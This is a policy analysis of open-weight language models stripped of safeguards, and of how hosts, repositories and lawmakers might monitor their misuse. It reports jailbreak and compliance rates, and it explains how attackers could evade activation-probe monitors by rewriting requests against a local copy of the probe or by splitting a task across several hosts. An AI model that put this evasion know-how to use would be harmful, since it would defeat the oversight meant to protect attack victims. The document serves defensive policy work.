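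A model stripped of its safeguards will comply with most harmful requests. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Overall, the models refused outright 57% of the time. Two of them were copies that third parties had stripped of safeguards, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 are similar. Its abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused only 6% and 14% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

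Some misusers don't need a stripped model, which mainly saves its user the work of disguising each request. In Hadley's test, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that gave research as the reason. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique.

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July but includes models with related tags such as "uncensored", so its count doesn't show how much the number grew after May. A later CBS News search for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 results. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large for differences in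 counting to explain. WXXI News attributes it to new software that does in minutes what used to take an expert much longer.

These models are still a tiny part of the site. AI Forensics (2026), a group that investigates online platforms, puts the total in July at over 2.9 million models, so about one in 450 carried such a tag.

The number of repositories is a poor measure of use. One uploader may publish the same stripped model at several precisions, and some copies may have hardly any users. But a search for tags misses models that their uploaders haven't tagged as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data from which someone had deliberately removed the safety material. Its base model had no safeguards either, so the result was probably uncensored but not labelled as such. To find such cases, the researchers mapped the links between models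 and datasets on Hugging Face, labelled a few known examples, and trained a program to infer the rest from those links.

Most evidence of how people use stripped models is anecdotal. WXXI News mentions users who generate pornography, a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also describes legitimate uses, such as simulating a terrorist attack so that police can prepare for one.

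### A host that sells stripped models

A customer can now use a large model with its refusals removed without owning special hardware. At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the refusals. Z.ai had released the original that same month. The startup advertises its version for offensive cybersecurity and for testing agents, as Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

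In October, Abliteration added a cheaper model made from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026) notes that the launch came the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. Abliteration said the model was for product owners and defenders. But in an earlier test by TechCrunch, the company's AI had agreed to write code for stealing passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen.

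Abliteration is as well placed to monitor its customers as Baseten is. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm. But the company markets its models on their lack of refusals, and its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* promises zero retention of prompts and answers. To stop only criminal hacking, it would also have to distinguish an authorised test of a company's network from a real attack, which can look identical in a transcript. It would need to know who the customer is and who owns the target, which is one reason for the proposals for identity checks.

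Other hosts sell similar models. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sends customers' requests to several providers of stripped GLM and DeepSeek models and automatically switches to another provider if one fails. If one provider added a monitor or shut down, customers of such a service might hardly notice.

No US federal rule required Abliteration to keep GLM-5.3's safeguards. Wright reports that the Trump administration's voluntary scheme for checking new models exempts open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell such access without regulation.

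### What can a repository do?

Hugging Face's policy gives it broad powers over uploaded content. The policy restricts content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove such content and suspend the uploader's account. It may also restrict a model that breaks none of the listed rules, after assessing the risk case by case, although ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no criteria for these decisions.

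The company has applied the policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. On 11 November Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered several other models, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. The uploader claimed that the second GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had produced working ransomware in tests.

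Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others. It may remove only models that people market for attacks and keep general-purpose ones without safeguards. That would explain why the uploader's second GLM-5.3 stayed up, but not why the model advertised with ransomware did, unless the moderators hadn't seen it. The site is so large that they may well have missed it. Hugging Face relies partly on users to report repositories, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that each report opens a public discussion.

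Uploaders can easily get around a rule about marketing by changing a model's name without changing its weights. A rule about what models can do would be harder to evade, and a repository could apply it by measuring each upload's safety gap, but it might also catch many ordinary models. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's step-by-step exploit tasks with its safeguards in place, so for that kind of work, banning copies with the safeguards removed would change little while the original stayed online.

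Such a ban would also affect defenders. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's story, reports that the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward also considers them effective tools for professionals investigating vulnerabilities. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an interest in saying so, and no public data confirm it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits are worth the risk.

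Hugging Face needed an open-weight model after the July break-in, but that is weaker evidence that defenders need models stripped of their safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) and the other accounts of the investigation don't mention any change to the model.

A repository that doesn't remove a model can still leave it out of search results, require users to apply for access, or label it clearly. To do any of these consistently, it first has to find the models. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tested apps on Hugging Face and identified those that could make sexual images of people without their consent. Something similar should work for text. Sending 100 harmful requests to each of the 6,500 tagged models would produce 650,000 answers to grade, which is manageable. Testing all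 2.9 million models on the site would produce 290 million. The repository could instead use family links, as in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, to choose which untagged models to test.

### Why removal doesn't recall copies

When a repository deletes a model, the copies that people have already downloaded keep working, and their holders can upload them somewhere else.

In November 2026, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* reported that the security firm Malspark had found five Hugging Face repositories with malicious files in GGUF, a format people use to run models at home. At least four of the five advertised an abliterated or uncensored model, so the attackers were apparently targeting people who wanted such models. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. On that day, an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, which distributes models for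 home use, and the copy's page showed 173 downloads.

KIberblick identified the copy by its hash. Repositories could share the hashes of files they remove and automatically block exact copies. This would stop malware re-uploaded unchanged, but not a stripped model saved at a different precision.

After the model-sharing site Civitai banned image generators that reproduce real people's likenesses, users uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face later removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there in June 2026. Weidmann told WXXI News that he is already working to keep his software available in case platforms remove abliterated models.

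Removing a model from a platform still has some effect. Woodward points out that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering a stripped model to everybody on a popular site is different. Taking it down deters people who would have used it only because it was easy to find, and does the most good in the first days, before many people have copies.

### Estimating how much misuse monitors catch

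The share of all misuse of open-weight models that monitors detect is

D = h × m × d

Here h is the share of misuse that runs on hosts, m is the share of hosted misuse that runs on hosts with a monitor, and d is the monitor's detection rate. Suppose h is 0.6 and m is 0.5, both invented for illustration, and d is 0.93, one of the detection rates reported for Goodfire's probes on Baseten. Then D is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.93, or about 28%.

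Of every 1,000 cases of misuse, the monitors would catch 279. They would miss 21 on the hosts they cover, another 300 would run on hosts without monitors, and 400 would run on the misusers' own machines. Better probes could catch at most 21 more cases, because the other 700 would never reach a monitor.

| Change from the starting values | h | m | d | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 28% |
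| The monitor becomes perfect | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Every host adds the monitor | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 56% |
| Fine-tuning weakens the probe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Misusers move to unmonitored hosts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 6% |
| Misusers move to their own machines | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 5% |

The value of m depends on where misusers go, so it can't be inferred from the number of hosts that install monitors. If nine in ten hosts had monitors but every misuser knew about the tenth, m could be close to zero.

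Monitoring may itself reduce h and m. Banning an attacker's account gives them a reason to go elsewhere, and so does publicly announcing the monitor. How many leave will depend on the effort involved. Moving to another host may take only a new account and a changed web address, while setting up a large model at home takes money and some skill, so m would probably fall first.

An average also doesn't show which users escape detection. Suppose 80% of misuse comes from casual users, with h at 0.7 and m at 0.6, and the rest from determined attackers, with both at 0.1. The monitors would catch 39% of the casual cases and about 1% of the determined ones, or 31% overall. But if the determined attackers caused 80% of the harm, the cases caught would account for less than 9% of the total harm.

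Casual misuse still matters. Hadley thinks the greatest terrorist risk comes from individuals who radicalise themselves online, and many of them may use whatever service is easiest to reach. A monitor could catch them even if it never caught a professional.

### What is known about self-hosted use?

The most detailed survey of self-hosted models comes from security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys. For 293 days, they scanned the internet for publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such computers in 130 countries.

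Many of the servers were online only briefly. The scans detected 36% of them just once, while a core of about 23,000 servers accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, and 72% of all copies used 4-bit weights. Nearly half of the servers let the model call tools, so it could do more than write text.

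At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This count may be low, since the researchers could not read the instructions on every server. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they could read them for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity, or about 1.9% of all the models they observed. These instructions don't prove that anyone did harm, and harmful instructions may be more or less common on the servers the researchers couldn't check.

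The survey gives a minimum for self-hosting but can't supply a value for h. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scans found only machines whose owners had changed that setting. They missed everyone who kept the default or used other software. The survey also counted servers, whereas h concerns misuse, and one server may handle far more requests than another.

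Strangers can also use many of the exposed machines without a password. SentinelLABS warns that a spammer could send work to such a machine while its owner pays for the electricity. The spammer would need neither a host nor their own hardware. About 5,000 of the machines were highly capable and averaged 87% uptime, so they could be reliable enough for this.

Companies that host models know how many requests they process but rarely publish how many are harmful. Download counts don't help much either, because a company may download a model many times in automated tests, while a criminal needs to download it only once.

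Hadley says Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, with at least 11 different tools. Police cases and incident reports like these probably overstate h, the share of misuse that runs on hosts, because investigators are more likely to discover AI use that left an account or a log. Suppose that 30% of misuse ran on hosts, and that investigators discovered half of those cases but only a tenth of the self-hosted ones. Out of 1,000 cases, they would find 150 on hosts and 70 on private machines, and would conclude that h was 68%, more than twice the true figure.

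### Does the cost of hardware keep misusers on hosts?

Hosts may see more of the most dangerous use than these doubts suggest, because very few people can run the largest models. The memory that a model's weights need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 14 billion parameters at 4 bits needs 7 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision, and its published files are slightly larger, at about 1,560 gigabytes. Loading them would fill 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing requests would take more. According to Tom's Hardware, running a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would also take an enormous amount of computing power.

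If 90% of the misuse of K3 ran on hosts, and half of that on monitored hosts, D would be 42%. The model that could do the most damage might then be the best monitored. Removing refusals from models of this size is also less certain to work. Hadley notes that it can make them worse at other tasks, though researchers have tried it on Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters.

Compression doesn't weaken this argument much, because K3's files already use only about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 2 bits the weights would still take up 700 gigabytes and fill nine of the same accelerators, and compression that severe usually makes a model noticeably worse. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so a patient user could save money by keeping most of the weights of a model like this in cheaper, slower memory. The model would then write slowly, which matters less for one piece of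 malicious code than for an attack that needs hundreds of agents at once.

Rented computers are a more serious difficulty. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, the 64 accelerators in Mozilla's configuration for K3 would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. Few private individuals would pay that, but a ransomware gang could. The cloud company would know who paid for the machines and how heavily they were used, but it normally wouldn't read the prompts, so renting counts as self-hosting and lowers h. Renting is already common for smaller models. In the Ollama survey, the largest cloud companies accounted for 32% of the exposed servers, the same share as home and telecom networks.

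Only one company also needs to pay for the hardware, since it can sell access to everyone else. In July 2026 Hadley described K3's size as a logistics barrier that would fall once somebody with the means decided to serve a stripped model of that class, which he imagined happening in a permissive jurisdiction. About a month later, Abliteration launched its version of GLM-5.3 in California. Such a company's customers still rely on a host because the hardware is expensive, so h stays high, but m falls. With h at 0.9 and m at 0.1, D would be about 8%.

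Smaller models are also catching up. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Finding new flaws is harder than exploiting published ones, so this doesn't make the small model equal to the large one. But many attacks rely on flaws that defenders know about but haven't yet fixed.

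Criminals would have good reasons to switch from hosted models to ones on their own machines once those were good enough. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects private models to let attackers manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in. Anthropic has documented criminals doing much the same with Claude, but nobody would have a comparable record if the model ran on a private machine.

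For any given level of ability, h is probably highest when the first large model reaches it, and falls as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a consumer graphics processor catch up in a year or less, which gives a rough idea of how long this takes. An article on Lawfare argues that governments should already be preparing for everybody to have a model as capable as Mythos 5.0 on their desk, and should put more effort into securing computer systems than into requiring guardrails. Defenders will need that security work whatever the hosts do. A host's monitor is most useful if it is ready on the day a large new model arrives, when most people who want to misuse the model still have to rent access.

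## What would platforms have to share, and what would make them do it?

A monitor covers only the traffic on its own host's machines. Suppose someone wants to steal a company's payroll records and divides the work among three hosts that all run Kimi K3.

| Host | What the user asks for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A script that lists every machine on a network and the software it runs | An administrator is making an inventory |
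| B | An explanation of a published security fix, and a test for servers that lack it | A company is checking its own servers |
| C | A program that compresses folders and sends them to an outside server at night, in small pieces | A company is setting up a backup |

Suppose also that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of these requests is five times as common among attackers as among other customers. A host that sees one of them should put the chance of an attack at about 0.5%. Anyone who saw all three could multiply the ratios. The odds would rise from 1:999 to 125:999, or about 11%. That isn't enough to ban the account, but it is enough to look more closely. (The true figure would be lower, because an honest administrator may well need all three programs.)

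To get from 0.5% to 11%, the hosts would have to share information about requests that none of them had flagged, and know that the three accounts belonged to one person. A list of banned accounts wouldn't help, since no host had any reason to ban this user. If 2% of harmless requests looked this suspicious, a host the size of Baseten would report 20 million harmless requests a day. Most customers would object to that, so the hosts would probably have to start by sharing less intrusive information, even though they would then miss this user.

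### A registry of tested files

The least intrusive part is a registry about models, which needs no customer data at all. Each entry would begin with the hashes of a model's files, including the prompt template and settings. It would then list:

- the tests that people have run on those files, with the date, the conditions and the tester's name
- any activation probe made for them, with the layer it reads, its threshold and its error rates
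- the parent model, if the files are a derivative
- faults found since release.

A host that wanted to offer GLM-5.3 would download the files, compute their hashes and use them to look up the model's entry. It would then load the probe from the entry and run it on a few hundred reference prompts with known scores. If the scores matched, the probe would be reading the right numbers. If they didn't, the host's copy of the model or its software would differ in some way, and the probe would need recalibrating before the host could rely on it. A model without an entry would count as untested, even if its parent had passed every test.

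A shared registry of probes would save a lot of work. If 15 hosts each served the same 20 models, they could fit 20 probes and make 300 short checks instead of fitting 300 probes separately.

Several of the firms likely to run a registry have a commercial interest in the results. Testers should therefore sign their entries, and anyone correcting a result should add the correction beside the original instead of replacing it. A developer or host could then dispute a bad result but couldn't quietly remove it.

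### Which requests count as harmful?

Hosts can share a classifier without agreeing on what counts as harm. Every host could run gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, but OpenAI says the developer using it always decides what policy it applies.

Suppose Host A forbids attack code for published flaws, and Host B allows it for security firms. Host A bans a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, and reports the account to Host B. Host B can't tell whether it allows what the customer did unless the report includes the rule, its version and a description of the customer's actions.

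Lawmakers have defined only the most extreme harms. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a pending US bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably fall below that threshold, but hosts would still want to hear about it. Hosts will probably find it easiest to agree on child sexual abuse material, where the law is clear, and on instructions for mass-casualty weapons. Agreeing on security work will be much harder, and monitors also raise many of their false alarms there.

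### A channel for incidents and banned accounts

When an incident concerns a model or a monitor, a host can warn other hosts without naming a customer. For example, it might discover a jailbreak that works on every copy of a model, or a probe that fails on long prompts. The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange already describe a confidential channel for such reports.

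Reports about people need more care. In the earlier example of a million sessions, a cascade correctly confirmed 837 sessions as malicious but wrongly confirmed 1,099 harmless ones. If hosts banned every account behind those sessions and shared the list, more than half of the people banned across all the platforms could be innocent. Hosts should share a ban only after a person has checked the evidence. Each report should expire after a set time, and the customer should be able to appeal it.

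Hosts also need a way to compare customers without handing each other their customer lists. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two hosts learn which entries they have in common and nothing about the rest. This is safer than sharing hashed phone numbers, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and someone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the matches.

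Because hosts are competitors, an agreement to refuse the same customers could also bring antitrust claims. American AI developers have asked Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security threats, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hosts that shared bans might need similar protection.

### The comparison with illegal images

Online services have shared hashes of known child sexual abuse images for more than a decade. Someone at an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children reviews an image once and adds its hash to a list. Services compare new uploads with the list using perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which barely change when somebody resizes or recompresses an image.

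SHA-256 hashes lack this tolerance, so a similar list for model files would miss a stripped model saved at a different precision. A repository could compare the weights themselves, but a stripped model's weights closely resemble those of its harmless parent as well as those of other stripped copies.

The comparison with abusive images mostly fails for requests to a model. An abusive image is illegal whoever has it, whereas a request for attack code may come from a criminal or from the owner of the system it targets. The same image also circulates for years, so one person's judgement about it remains useful, but an attacker can word a request differently every time and can have a model do this.

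Lantern is a closer precedent. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, started the programme in 2023, and participating companies share signals such as email addresses and usernames linked to accounts that broke their child safety rules. A signal isn't proof, so each company investigates before it acts. Hosts could adopt that rule, though they would have to apply it to conduct whose legality is much less clear.

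### Session review without stored sessions

Reviewing a whole session requires a record of it. Baseten says that its service on Microsoft Foundry stores no prompts or responses. In the three-host example, Host C might become suspicious a week later and ask A and B what the same customer had requested. If both had promised zero data retention, they would have nothing to send.

A host could keep a running score for each account instead of the text. After each request, it would update the total R with the monitor's latest score z:

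R ← 0.9 × R + z

R settles at about 1 for a customer whose requests score 0.1 on average, and at about 4 for one whose requests average 0.4. The host stores one number per account, and old requests gradually stop counting. Baseten's promise, as worded, covers prompts and responses, so it may permit a score like this, but the host should tell the customer about it in the contract. With only the score, a reviewer can't see what the customer did and the customer can't show that the alarm was wrong, which is a serious weakness.

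The alternative is to make an exception for flagged sessions, as OpenRouter does for child sexual abuse material. The size of the exception would depend on the false-positive rate. At 5.5%, the host would keep one harmless session in 18, and customers would be unlikely to consider that zero retention. If a second monitor checked each flag before the host deleted the text and brought the rate down to 0.11%, the host would keep about one in 900.

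Customers could also hold the records themselves and release them after an alarm. This suits a bank that wants to know why its own agent misbehaved, but a criminal would delete the records.

Information about one customer may already be split between companies. Microsoft bills customers who use Baseten through Foundry, so it knows who pays, while Baseten runs the model and can read the activations. Baseten also offers a US data zone for customers that have to keep their data in the country. Sending reports to a channel run outside the US could break that arrangement unless the reports contained no customer data.

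### Should the probes be public?

Researchers can check a published probe for faults, such as dependence on one tag in the prompt. But attackers can also run the same open-weight model on their own machine, compute the probe's score for each draft of a request, and keep rewriting until the score falls below the threshold.

Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of getting past the probe, so an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average. On a monitored host, about 19 of those attempts would raise an alarm, and the host would probably close the account. If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, nobody else would see the attempts.

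Keeping the probe secret helps less with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because an attacker who has the weights can train a similar probe on similar examples. A request that fools the attacker's probe may also fool the platform's. Kramár and colleagues found that none of their methods substantially reduced the success of attackers who adapt, but their probes were for Gemini, whose weights are private.

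A reasonable compromise would be to publish the training method, the error rates and any probes that hosts have retired, and to give vetted researchers access to the probes still in use. Each host could also train its own probes on different examples, though it isn't known how much harder that would make it to build an attack that works on all of them.

### What happens when a shared service fails?

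If every host used one probe, an attacker who found a way past it could use it everywhere. Separate probes avoid this problem but create another. Suppose three hosts have monitors that each catch 93% of attacks, with independent errors, and the attacker tries all three. The chance that at least one misses the attack is

1 − 0.93³ = 0.196, or about 20%

With one shared probe that gives the same answer on every host, the chance is 7%. The incident channel could combine the advantages of shared and separate probes. If it carried the first host's ban to the others before the attacker reached them, the attacker would get only one try, even with separate probes.

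A faulty update would also spread quickly. If a wrong threshold raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5%, a host handling a billion requests a day would go from 1 million false alarms a day to 50 million. Hosts should test each update on a small share of their traffic first, and keep a local copy of the previous version in case the registry is unavailable or wrong.

Attackers might break in to mark a stripped model as tested, add a competitor to the list of banned customers, or find out which security firms were working on which flaws. The July breach of Hugging Face showed that a shared repository can be compromised. When Nvidia announced its alliance afterwards, it said that critical industries should "avoid single points of failure", according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The same advice applies to a safety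 service that every host depends on. Signed entries and several independent copies of the registry would limit the damage from a break-in, but the list of banned customers would remain sensitive wherever it was kept.

### Identity checks

Banning a customer does little if they can open another account with a new email address. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers, suggests requiring hosts to use classifiers and check customers' identities. Verified identities would let hosts recognise banned customers and, with the customer's consent or a legal basis, connect accounts at different hosts. Verification could also help honest users, because hosts could give more freedom to a security firm that had proved who it was and which systems it was authorised to test.

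The checks would burden students, hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists working under a hostile government. Criminals can get around them by using stolen documents or paying someone else to open the account. Hosts could reserve the checks for higher-risk services, such as hosting models that can build exploits or renting out dozens of accelerators. This would spare ordinary users but leave gaps.

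The companies whose customers most need checking may be the least likely to take part voluntarily. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that the startup, which sells uncensored models, had not introduced robust identity verification. It offers a moderation layer, but customers set the guardrails themselves.

### Who should be responsible?

Goodfire's Dan Balsam places responsibility on whoever runs the computers. This makes practical sense, because a host can read a model's activations and stop an answer, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells monitors to hosts.

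The principle is hard to apply to rented machines. A cloud company owns the accelerators, but the tenant chooses the model, and the company doesn't normally read the prompts. A criminal tenant will ignore a duty placed on tenants, while a duty placed on the cloud company would force it to inspect work that its customers expect to be private. The company could instead check who rents large clusters and respond to reports of misuse.

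Developers could try to pass safety duties to hosts through the licence, but many choose licences that impose almost no conditions. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Hosts can use these models commercially without registering or monitoring anybody. Stricter terms are difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

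In the July letter, more than 70 companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urge policymakers not to prohibit them, according to CBS News. The letter leaves open who should monitor hosted models, so a government could follow its advice and still require monitoring on hosting platforms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees with the companies about safeguards, but he also isn't asking for a ban. In a post quoted by AE Studio (2026), he argues that testing should determine whether open models add risk and whether anyone can reduce it.

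The Manhattan Institute's risk evaluations would take place before a model is released, while Balsam's and Yoon's proposals deal with later stages. A country could adopt all three. A host's monitor can also cover a Chinese model whose developer released it without such an evaluation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider has to prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

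Open-weight developers can be exempt from the first two. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that to qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence, not charge for it, and publish its parameters, architecture and information about its use. Requiring payment for commercial use counts as charging. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the developer does so only for security and without commercial gain (according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). A developer could therefore check downloaders' identities for security reasons and keep the exemption.

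The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether or not the weights are public, providers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so the code directs them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

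A host that runs unmodified Kimi K3 under Moonshot's name would not normally be the model's provider, so the Act doesn't generally require it to install activation probes, search for misuse or tell other hosts about banned customers. If the host builds its own chatbot around the model, it takes on separate duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifying a model makes someone a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

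Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone would have to train it further on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A company that used 100 million tokens of its own documents would reach only 0.002% of that amount. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, so a firm that strips them from a systemic-risk model and sells access would probably stay far below the threshold, even though it has removed safeguards that the developer had to provide. The criterion is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Commission or a court could take a different view of such a firm.

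Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold must comply with all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For other models, the new provider has to document only its own modification.

### What the pending US bills would require

As of 4 December 2026, no US federal law required hosts to monitor open-weight models or share what they found. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* explains that President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up voluntary vetting of advanced models. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

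*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes a different approach.

| Proposal | Who would test or supervise | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
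| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Tests before internal or external use, federal safety standards, incident reports, and liability for a model's unintended actions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The ability to shut a system down, and incident reports within 15 days |

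Rep. Lori Trahan is behind the revised FRONTIER Act, and Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Their outline, presented by Jacobs' office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

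The three main bills focus on developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required companies that train frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other firms' tools would have had the lightest duties. A host like Baseten runs models that other companies trained, so a similar law might require little of it.

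The power to block a model could matter more to hosts. If Moonshot has already published a model's weights from China, an American regulator can't prevent the release. Depending on how Congress words the power, the regulator may be able to order American hosts and repositories to stop offering the files, but copies already downloaded would still run.

The AI Kill Switch Act mentions operators directly, but few hosts would meet its conditions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. It would apply to a company selling access to such a system only if the company took in at least $500 million from it the year before. Revenue from a popular open-weight model is split among many hosts, so each could stay below $500 million. A company above that threshold could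 be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, so several generations of them could appear before then.

None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act faster than Congress. California would be an especially useful place to start, because a state law requiring monitors at hosts could reach both Baseten, which is based in San Francisco, and Abliteration, which is based in Palo Alto.

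At least one earlier federal proposal included hosts. A Senate bill that lapsed with the previous U.S. Congress had a section on overseeing infrastructure-as-a-service, the business of renting out computers over the internet.

### Why customers can leave a voluntary scheme

Many hosts sell access to the same open-weight models, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. A host that joins a voluntary scheme pays for its monitors, handles complaints about false alarms and loses some customers, who can move to a host that stayed out. The benefits go largely to people who would otherwise have been victims of an attack, and those people don't pay the host.

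A misuser, or a security consultant tired of false alarms, can then switch to the other host and keep using the same model. The three-host user could avoid every member of the scheme. If all hosts in one country had to join, customers could still avoid the scheme by using a host abroad or running the model themselves, though either would take more effort.

The same thing can happen between countries. In August, US senators warned in the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's unpredictable approach increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. The letter is about access to models rather than monitoring, but a badly designed duty on American hosts could also send honest customers abroad.

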